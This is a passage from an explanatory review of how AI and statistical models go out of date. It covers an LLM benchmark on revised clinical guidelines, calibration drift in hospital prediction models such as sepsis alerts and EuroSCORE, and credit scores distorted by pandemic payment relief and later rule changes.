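The main results all come from the full-evidence condition. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the revision, whether it was clinically correct and whether it incorporated every clinically important part of the change. For example, suppose an old guideline strongly recommends a drug for everyone over 65, and the new one recommends it only weakly and only for those with diabetes. An answer that restricts the drug to people with diabetes but omits that the recommendation is now weak recognises the revision without fully incorporating it, though it may still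 be clinically correct.

All 14 models recognised revisions more often than they fully incorporated them. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

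The gap between recognition and full incorporation was smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.1 percentage points. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but their gaps were not significantly narrower. MedGemma, which was trained on medical text, also had a gap.

Incomplete answers are often clinically correct. Sol's answers were incomplete 22.1% of the time and clinically wrong 8.4% of the time, so even if every wrong answer was also incomplete, more than 60% of the incomplete answers were clinically correct.

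#### Which revisions went worst

The researchers analysed Qwen3-4B, a small model, in more detail. It did worst on replacements, where the new guideline replaces the old advice on a question with different advice. It recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It did best on removals, fully incorporating 72.0%. Differences across the 12 types of change as a whole were not statistically significant, so the order of the types in between may be due to chance.

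Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated guidance in only 5.9%, so most of the failures came from omissions and other errors. Outdated guidance was most common after changes to the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) and after a guideline widened the group of eligible patients (10.6%). It was least common for new recommendations (3.0%), where there is little old advice to keep. New recommendations make up almost a third of the benchmark, so the rate is probably higher than 5.9% for recommendations that replace or modify earlier ones.

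Zeng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. Outdated guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the update hardly changed, at 59.3%, which would fit if the model was mostly leaving out details rather than repeating the old text.

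#### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and scored the answers, so a misreading at one stage could carry over to the next. When GPT-5.6 Sol rescored all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was nearly the same (31.4 points, against 32.3 with GPT-5's scoring).

Two surgeons, one orthopaedic and one cardiac, also assessed 300 responses without seeing GPT-5's scores. After settling their disagreements, they judged that 92.3% recognised the revision, 52.0% fully incorporated it and 79.3% were clinically correct. GPT-5 was somewhat more lenient, rating 57.3% of the same responses as fully incorporating the revision. Of the 144 responses that the surgeons judged incomplete, 61 (42%) were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra replacements and other selected types of revision, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. Many of the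 guidelines also fall outside the surgeons' specialties.

The task itself may have caused some omissions. Models had to answer concisely and received extracted passages rather than the whole guideline. GPT-5 confirmed that the full guideline supported each updated recommendation, but a passage could still have lacked a detail that the scoring required.

ChronoEvo does not test whether a system can find the right guideline or decide which version applies. In a working system, those errors would add to the ones it measures. For example, if a search supplied the new text 90% of the time (a hypothetical figure) and the model fully incorporated it in 78% of those cases, about 70% of answers would fully incorporate the new text.

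### Clinical search tools and general models

Many doctors now use search tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw on selected medical literature. Two comparisons published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether these tools or general models give better answers, and neither tested whether the answers were up to date.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published the first comparison in *Nature Medicine* in June. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both clinical tools on all three tests:

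- On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, as eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports.
- On HealthBench, a set of simulated health conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.
- On 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice, three of 12 physicians rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

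Exam questions have fixed answers, so they cannot test whether a system has kept up with later guidelines. OpenEvidence objected that the general models might have seen the published test questions in training, and accused the researchers of not disclosing a conflict of interest. Oermann said they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. The questions from practice avoid the objection about training, and two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed found them the most convincing part of the study.

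The second comparison favoured OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The answers came from OpenEvidence and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with web search on. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points.

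OpenEvidence emailed the surveys and paid the physicians, although independent researchers analysed the data. The source of the questions may matter more, because in each comparison the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Oermann's team took its questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. OpenEvidence also came first on questions from HealthBench, but by a smaller margin.

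Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and tended to rank the systems in the opposite order to the physicians. This suggests some caution about ChronoEvo, where GPT-5 scored the answers and three other OpenAI models scored highest. The risk of bias is probably smaller there, because GPT-5 had the correct recommendation to compare each answer with.

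The physicians in the second comparison rated accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. In the main analysis they saw the answers without citations, so they could not easily tell which edition of a guideline an answer relied on. They typically spent about two minutes on each pair. In either study, a physician who knew of a recent revision could have marked down an outdated answer for accuracy or correctness. But neither study separately measured how current the answers were, so a clinical tool's higher or lower rating does not show whether its answers were more up to date.

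## How clinical prediction models decay as care changes

A clinical prediction model calculates a patient's risk with weights it learned from earlier patients, and those weights stay the same while care changes. Unlike a language model, it cannot use the text of a new guideline. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that every prediction model therefore has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

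The table shows seven ways a model can go wrong. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors recognise the condition partly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | The hospital opens a heart-surgery unit | Many patients differ from those in the training data |
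| Treatment | Doctors stop using a drug that harms the kidneys | Predicted risks are too high |
| Disease definition | A smaller rise in creatinine now counts as kidney injury | Predicted risks are too low |
| Coding system | Diagnoses move from ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 codes | Existing illnesses disappear from the model's inputs |
| Assay or scanner | A new laboratory test gives slightly lower creatinine readings | Patients look healthier than they are |
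| Who gets tested, and when | Staff test everyone daily instead of only patients they worry about | Mild cases come to light, and having had a test no longer signals concern |
| The model's own effect | Doctors act on its alerts and prevent some injuries | High-risk patients do better than predicted |

In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer version of an international list of diagnosis codes. The code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9, so a model that counts only the old code would miss diabetes in a patient's new records. Hospitals know the date of such a change in advance, as they would with a revised rule, whereas patient mix and treatment usually change gradually.

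A model can depend on equipment more than its developers expect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a fracture higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and types of order were associated with fractures, so a new scanner could make its predictions less accurate even if the images were better.

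The model's own effect on care is the hardest to measure. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent half of the expected injuries, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients without the alert.

### Calibration-in-the-large and calibration slope

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank them well and still give every patient a risk that is far too high, so researchers measure calibration separately. For n patients, let p_i be the predicted risk of patient i, and let y_i be 1 if the event happened to that patient and 0 if it did not. Calibration-in-the-large compares two averages:

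mean predicted risk = (1/n) × Σ p_i

observed event rate = (1/n) × Σ y_i

A fuller check, set out in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, fits a small second model that predicts the outcomes from the first model's risks:

logit(Pr(y_i = 1)) = α + β × logit(p_i), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here β is the calibration slope and α is the calibration intercept. Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. To express calibration-in-the-large on this scale, statisticians fix β at 1 and estimate only α. A negative α then means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive α means they are too low.

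A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. As *Perioperative risk scores* points out, such a model may still be reliable for patients at medium risk. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together.

### A treatment that halves the risk

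In this invented example, a model sorts 10,000 patients into three groups and predicts their risks perfectly. A new treatment then halves everyone's risk, but nobody changes the model.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6,000 | 4% | 240 | 120 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 12% | 360 | 180 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 9% | 900 | 450 |

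The order of the groups stays the same, and the AUC barely changes (from 0.72 to 0.71). But the model still predicts an average risk of 9%, twice the true 4.5%. The intercept with β fixed at 1 falls from 0 to about −0.8, while the slope stays above 0.9.

Now suppose the hospital gives a preventive drug to every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%, because it considers the side effects acceptable only at that risk or higher. Before the new treatment, 4,000 patients got the drug, and all of them had a true risk above 10%. Afterwards the same 4,000 get it, but only the 1,000 in the high-risk group still have a true risk above 10%. The other 3,000 have a risk of 6%, which is too low to justify the side effects by the hospital's own standard. A monthly AUC report would not reveal the problem.

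The ranking stays the same here because the treatment helps everyone equally. If doctors gave it only to the high-risk group and it cut that group's risk from 30% to 3%, the patients with the highest scores would be among the safest, and the AUC would fall as well.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk as the years passed. Van Calster and colleagues summarise an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its predictions had risen from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The predictions rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, even though fewer died.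 Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Sharon Davis and colleagues documented the same problem across several kinds of model in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, using data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. They tested each model on patients from the following nine years.

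All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but all overpredicted the risk of kidney injury. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If a model had kept predicting 7.7% on average, its predicted risks would have been about 24% too high by the end. The patient population also became older, and more patients had a history of diabetes or cancer.

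Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between the models corresponded with changes in how individual risk factors related to the outcome.

In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for deaths within 30 days, using models built on admissions from 2006. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, reports the same general result. The models' ranking of patients by risk was robust, but calibration worsened for every method, and random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

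Later evidence does not always favour the more complex models. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study in which Iwagami and colleagues predicted hospital readmissions and tested their models on later patients. Logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were somewhat too extreme. The two results are compatible, because a model can have a good slope and still overpredict for everyone. A hospital therefore has to check its own model rather than assume that a certain type of model will stay accurate.

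### When the record system changes

A model can fail even if patients and treatments stay the same. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software in which its intensive-care staff recorded measurements. Heart rate had been item 211 in the old system and became item 220045 in the new one. A model that had learned to use item 211 received no heart-rate data for new patients, even though staff were still recording it under the new number.

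The hospital's records are the basis of MIMIC-III, a public dataset that many researchers use to develop clinical models. The public version disguises the dates of care, so most researchers mix patients from all years when they split them into training and test groups. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the actual years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days.

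In their main comparison, they retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the next year. They did this once with the 181 original laboratory tests and vital signs, and once with those measurements grouped by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that the two heart-rate items became one. The table gives the results for predicting deaths. The largest drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year.

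| Model | Mean AUC, original items | Largest drop | Mean AUC, grouped items | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D neural network | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Annual retraining did not prevent the drop, because data from before the switch contained none of the new item numbers. Only GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover, and that took about two years of new data. For predictions of length of stay, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

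Mixing the years hid much of the drop in performance. With the original items, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 when training and test patients came from all years, but 0.76 when it was tested on patients from later years than those it was trained on. With grouped items, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85.

The grouping required clinical knowledge and applies only to this hospital's data. Nestor and colleagues also tried automatic grouping based on the item descriptions, which helped some models but not others. The 2008 switch is an extreme case, because every measurement got a new identifier at once. But Jeanselme and colleagues cite later work by Guo and colleagues on the same dataset, in which general-purpose techniques for helping models handle unfamiliar data failed to improve performance across years.

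### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the hospital records software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff when patients are at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before much independent evidence was available. In a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several independent evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

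These results do not show that the model decayed, since it may never have worked well at the hospitals that tested it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several possible causes of the results, including the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is little use as a warning. Using these orders also makes the model depend on prescribing habits, which vary between hospitals and over time.

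The COVID-19 pandemic then suddenly changed the mix of patients in hospital. A study of 24 US hospitals found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the increase was probably justified, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis and hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients. Staff had to deal with every alert, and the number of alerts alone does not show how many were false.

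#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it alongside the original on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

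The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many cases. The data come from the period immediately after each site introduced the new version, so they do not show how well its performance holds up over time.

#### One model, three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version of the model silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and scored the same predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against three definitions in current use.

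| Definition and main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, for research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The model was trained on cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition. If a hospital calibrated the model's predicted risks to that definition and then adopted SEP-1, the predictions would be about two and a half times too high on average, even though the patients had not changed. The AUC, however, would rise from 0.89 to 0.94.

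### Suicide risk at two health systems

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether developers can prepare a model for changes that have not happened yet. It proposes a method called ADAPT and applies it to patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham. The models estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within a year of a hospital or clinic visit, using data that cover both the move to ICD-10 and the pandemic.

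ADAPT has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and one to the current year. Each model consists of a list of weights.
2. Form weighted averages of these models, and keep those that still predict reasonably well for current patients that the current-year model has not seen. These represent possible futures.
3. Choose the single model whose worst error across these possible futures is as small as possible.

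The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. It needs only the weights of the older models, not old patient records, which helps protect privacy.

To measure ageing, Xiong and colleagues compared a model trained Δ years before the test year t with one trained in year t, and tested both on patients from year t:

loss = (AUC of the new model − AUC of the old model) / (AUC of the new model − 0.5)

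They averaged this over the available years. For example, if a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an older one has 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10% of the new model's advantage over guessing. The table gives the results at Mass General Brigham.

| Method | AUC in the training year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| One model trained on all years so far | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
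| TransGLM, which borrows from similar years | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst past year | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance fell the least over eight years, but it started from a lower level. The performance of a model trained only on the current year fell by more than 17% over the same period. The Massachusetts models also worked on patients at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, where ADAPT's performance fell by 2.6% after two years.

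These losses are in how well the models rank patients by risk, and Xiong and colleagues do not report calibration. Calibration would be hard to assess in their sample, which includes every suicide attempt but only 20 other patients for each one. Attempts therefore make up almost 5% of the sample, so the models' scores would need correcting before a doctor could read them as actual risks. The researchers also tested their own method on past records, not in patient care. They acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

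### Changes in when staff record data

In an August 2025 paper, Jeanselme and colleagues examined a subtler change they call "clinical presence shift", in which staff order tests more or less often or choose different ones. Their data, the public version of MIMIC-III, hides the years but keeps the days of the week, so they used weekends, when staff order tests differently, as a stand-in for a change in practice.

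One study trained some models on patients admitted on weekdays and others on an equal number admitted at weekends, then tested both sets on a third group, also admitted at weekends. The difference between the two sets shows how much accuracy is lost by training on weekday rather than weekend patients. Accuracy was measured with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but also takes account of when patients die.

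Ignoring the timing of tests did not protect models in this experiment, though developers sometimes leave timing out because they expect it to change. A neural network that ignored timing lost 0.016. The researchers' model, which also learns to predict when the next tests will happen and which ones they will be, lost 0.011, as did a simpler network that received timing as an extra input. These differences could be due to chance, because the standard deviations were about 0.01. Weekend patients also differ from weekday patients in other ways, and the experiment did not test a change over years.

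### The matrix of training and test periods

A single test year can be unusually easy or hard, which makes it difficult to tell how fast a model ages. In their July 2026 paper, Holzinger and Colletti avoid this by testing every version of a model on every period. They divide the data into K periods and train one version on all data up to the end of each. The entry M_ij in the resulting matrix is the performance on period j of the version trained up to period i. They summarise the matrix with three numbers:

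- The in-distribution score is the average of the entries with j = i, where a version is tested on other data from its last training period.
- The future score is the average of the entries with j > i.
- The decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score, for measures where higher is better.

They tested the method on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, not on clinical data. The portraits span more than a century, and the task was to identify each student's sex. Large convolutional networks, which pick out local details in an image, scored about 93% in distribution and 79% on future years. A small, simple network fell only from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the most accurate model at training time often decays fastest. The convolutional networks were still more accurate on average, though, and lost their lead only in the most distant years.

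The same matrix would suit hospital records. Xiong and colleagues effectively computed one column when they tested models from successive years on patients from 2020. In a full matrix for the Boston intensive-care data, gradual changes in care would lower the scores a little with each later test year. The 2008 switch would appear as a sharp drop in scores when models trained before it are tested on later years.

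### Models that stayed stable

Some models' performance changes little over the periods in which researchers test them. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes an intensive-care model by Hourani and colleagues that kept an AUC above 0.80 on later patients and at other locations. Dutta and colleagues checked the second Epic model weekly and detected no drift between March and August 2024, about a year after the period that supplied its training data. That test lasted only six months, though, and no major change like the one in Boston in 2008 occurred during it.

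Most of this evidence concerns ranking. In the kidney-injury and EuroSCORE studies, ranking was also stable while calibration got worse. The review cites an appraisal by Vagliano and colleagues, which found that studies of machine-learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, published in 2024, checked both. It followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Their AUCs did not vary significantly over the years, but calibration shifted for some of the delirium and sepsis models. The researchers then used decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones at different thresholds. They found that the shifts had not made the models less useful. This can happen if the errors are small, or if few patients have risks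 close enough to the threshold for an error to change their treatment. In the invented example above, 3,000 patients had risks that close to the threshold.

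## How credit, fraud and market models decay as rules and instruments change

Like clinical models, credit scores lose accuracy over time, partly because borrowers and economic conditions change. A government can also change what lenders record about a loan, which alters a score's inputs even if borrowers behave as before. The United States did this on a large scale in 2020.

### Payment relief and the credit file

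A US credit score is a prediction calculated from a person's credit report, a record of loans and payments that companies called credit bureaus compile from lenders' data. The main inputs are payment history, loan balances and card utilization (the share of a credit card limit in use). The Equifax Risk Score, which most of the studies below use, predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a loan within 24 months.

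In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, which let people with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year and automatically paused payments on federal student loans. Such a pause is called forbearance. Lenders can ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due, but *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the act required them to report it as current. Accounts that were already delinquent kept that status until the borrower caught up, according to the text quoted in BCLP's *The CARES Act Modifications to FCRA Obligations on Furnishers of Credit Information*. For federal student loans, however, the government marked even delinquent loans as current.

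Suppose a homeowner with a clean record loses her job in April 2020. The rule affects her score in these steps:

1. She enters forbearance and stops paying her mortgage.
2. The lender reports the mortgage as current.
3. Her credit report shows another month without a missed payment.
4. The scoring model, whose weights date from before the pandemic, treats that month as a sign that she can pay.
5. Her score stays the same or rises, and a car dealer offers her a loan at an interest rate that is too low for her actual risk.

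This is a concept shift. "Current" had meant that the borrower had paid, but now also included people who had paid nothing, so the same input indicated a different risk.

Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, compared how much missed mortgage payments lowered credit scores in 2019 and 2020. They studied households that were paying their mortgage in the first quarter of the year and then missed at least one quarter of payments. For households with no other overdue loans, the first missed quarter lowered the score by 13.7 points in 2019 and 0.9 points in 2020.

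Many credit scores even rose. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that mortgage borrowers who had used forbearance gained an average of 14 points in the year to March 2021, compared with 7 for those who had not. Borrowers with scores below 620 gained 57 points, but some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because low scores tend to recover as missed payments age.

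### How much of the rise came from relief

Researchers disagree about how much forbearance raised credit scores across the population. Goodman and colleagues think it was the main cause of the increase. They point out that scores rose most at the bottom of the distribution, where reported delinquencies on mortgages and student loans fell sharply.

Kowalik and colleagues attribute more of the rise to lower card utilization. In their data, a 10-percentage-point fall in utilization went with a 9-point rise in the score. They estimate that lower utilization explains about 30% of the rise for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the rest. Fewer than 2% of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. Even if each had lost 13 points, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020, instead of 4.4.

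That calculation leaves out student loans, where the effect on some borrowers was large. Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) reports that the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent on a student loan in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Relief may therefore explain more of the overall rise than Kowalik and colleagues estimate, but neither study measured the total effect of relief.

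The fall in card utilization was real, but it may have been a poor guide to future risk. Government payments helped people reduce their card debt, and lockdowns gave them fewer ways to spend money. A model trained before 2020 could not distinguish these temporary effects from a lasting improvement in someone's finances.

### What a given score meant afterwards

The share of people with subprime credit scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) examined how this affected delinquency rates by recalculating the rates for the third quarter of 2023 using each borrower's score from the end of 2019. The table shows the percentage of balances at least 30 days overdue.

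| Score | Auto loans, recent scores | Auto loans, 2019 scores | Credit cards, recent scores | Credit cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| 620 to 719 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| 720 and above | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| All | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A lender that still expected about 10% of subprime auto balances to be overdue would have underestimated the rate by about a third. The rate was higher mainly because safer borrowers had moved out of the subprime group, leaving it smaller and riskier. Subprime borrowers owed 17% of all auto balances when classified by recent scores, compared with 24% when classified by 2019 scores. Their overdue balances made up nearly the same share of all auto balances in both cases, about 2.6% with recent scores and 2.5% with 2019 scores.

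The auto delinquency rate in the middle group hardly changed, so many of the people who moved up may have deserved their higher scores. The group's credit card delinquency rate was about a fifth higher, which is less reassuring. Driscoll and colleagues warn against treating the recalculated rates as the "true" ones, because scores would have changed after 2019 even without a pandemic.

*The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* looks at people whose scores had recently risen from below 600 to above 600. Before the pandemic, their card delinquency followed a pattern similar to the whole population's. Afterwards, the gap widened and stayed wider. This fits the idea that their scores had risen for temporary reasons, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of payment relief from that of government income support or lower spending.

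A credit score can remain nearly as predictive when some missed payments are hidden. Between 2015 and 2024, 68 million Americans had a "disaster flag" on their credit report, which marks people affected by a natural disaster. In *Disaster Flags*, Guttman-Kenney (2025) estimated that going further and hiding every delinquency of everyone exposed to a disaster would remove 2% to 33% of all delinquencies but reduce predictive performance by only 0.1% to 0.5%. The rest of a credit report presumably contains much of the same information. Pandemic relief applied to the whole country and lasted for years on student loans, so it could have reduced predictive performance more.

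### When missed student-loan payments reappeared

The pause on federal student loan payments lasted until September 2023, and missed payments did not appear on credit reports for another year. To count them, Liberty Street Economics combined credit-bureau data with the government's loan records. At the end of September 2024, 9.7 million borrowers were more than 30 days overdue, and their overdue loans made up 15.6% of student-loan balances.

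When reporting resumed, the student loan delinquency rate on credit reports jumped from below 1% to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). That rate counts only balances at least 90 days overdue, so it is not directly comparable with the 15.6%. More than 2.2 million borrowers saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points. Those who had started above 720 lost 177 points on average.

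The volume of overdue student loans returned to its earlier level soon after payments resumed in 2023, but credit reports showed a sudden rise only in early 2025. More than half of the newly delinquent borrowers already had low credit scores, below 620. However, 2.4 million had scores above that, and many of them could have qualified for new loans before the missed payments appeared on their reports.

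### Medical debts

In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to remove unpaid medical bills from US credit reports. CBS News' *Federal judge reverses a CFPB rule to strip medical debt* reports that it would have affected about 15 million people. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), vacated the rule on 11 July 2025, after the CFPB had joined the plaintiffs in asking it to. Federal law therefore still allows credit bureaus to report medical debts, and lenders to consider them, if the entries are coded to protect the patient's privacy.

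The three largest credit bureaus had already voluntarily removed paid medical collections from credit reports in 2022 and medical collections under $500 in 2023. In *Federal Court Vacates CFPB's Medical Debt Rule, Finds FCRA Preempts State Laws*, the law firm Brownstein interprets the Texas decision as finding that federal law overrides state restrictions, but one district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

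Without these entries, a scoring model treats a person with an unpaid hospital bill the same as a person without one. The loss of accuracy depends on how well medical debt predicts missed loan payments, and the CFPB argued that it is often a poor indicator of creditworthiness. Developers can prepare for this change more easily than for payment relief. They can delete medical debts from old credit reports, retrain the model on what remains and measure the difference in accuracy. They could not have done the same for forbearance in early 2020, because they did not know who would use it or how those people would repay. However, a lender that switched to a retrained model before July 2025 would have prepared for a rule that never took effect.

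### Outcomes that come late or never

A lender whose credit score predicts default over 24 months has to wait two years for complete results, whereas a hospital learns within days whether a patient has developed kidney injury. Because of this label delay, a model built in early 2022 on complete outcomes could use only loans made in early 2020 or before. The lender can check the model sooner by counting payments that are 30 days late, but not all borrowers who pay late go on to default.

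Payment relief also affected the outcomes themselves. If a borrower in forbearance counts as current, the lender's records show no default. A model that had correctly identified this borrower as risky then seems to have overestimated the risk. A model retrained on these records learns that such borrowers are safe.

Lenders also see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. Suppose 1,000 people with a score of 600 apply for a loan, and 200 of them would default. The lender checks their jobs by hand and accepts the 300 with the steadiest work, of whom 24 (8%) default. Of the 700 it rejects, 176 (25%) would have defaulted. If the lender trains a model on the accepted loans without information about jobs, the model will predict an 8% risk of default for a score of 600. When the lender later drops the manual check and relies on the model, the true default rate at that score will be 20%.

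The pandemic probably made this problem worse. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that people with low credit scores received fewer auto loans even though their credit inquiries increased, which suggests that lenders had become more selective. Goodman and colleagues also found that the success rate of low-scoring applicants for new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic. Loans made in that period therefore went to an unusual group of applicants. A lender can reduce the bias by accepting a small random sample of the people it would otherwise reject, but it has to bear the extra losses.

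### Fraudsters and traders who adapt

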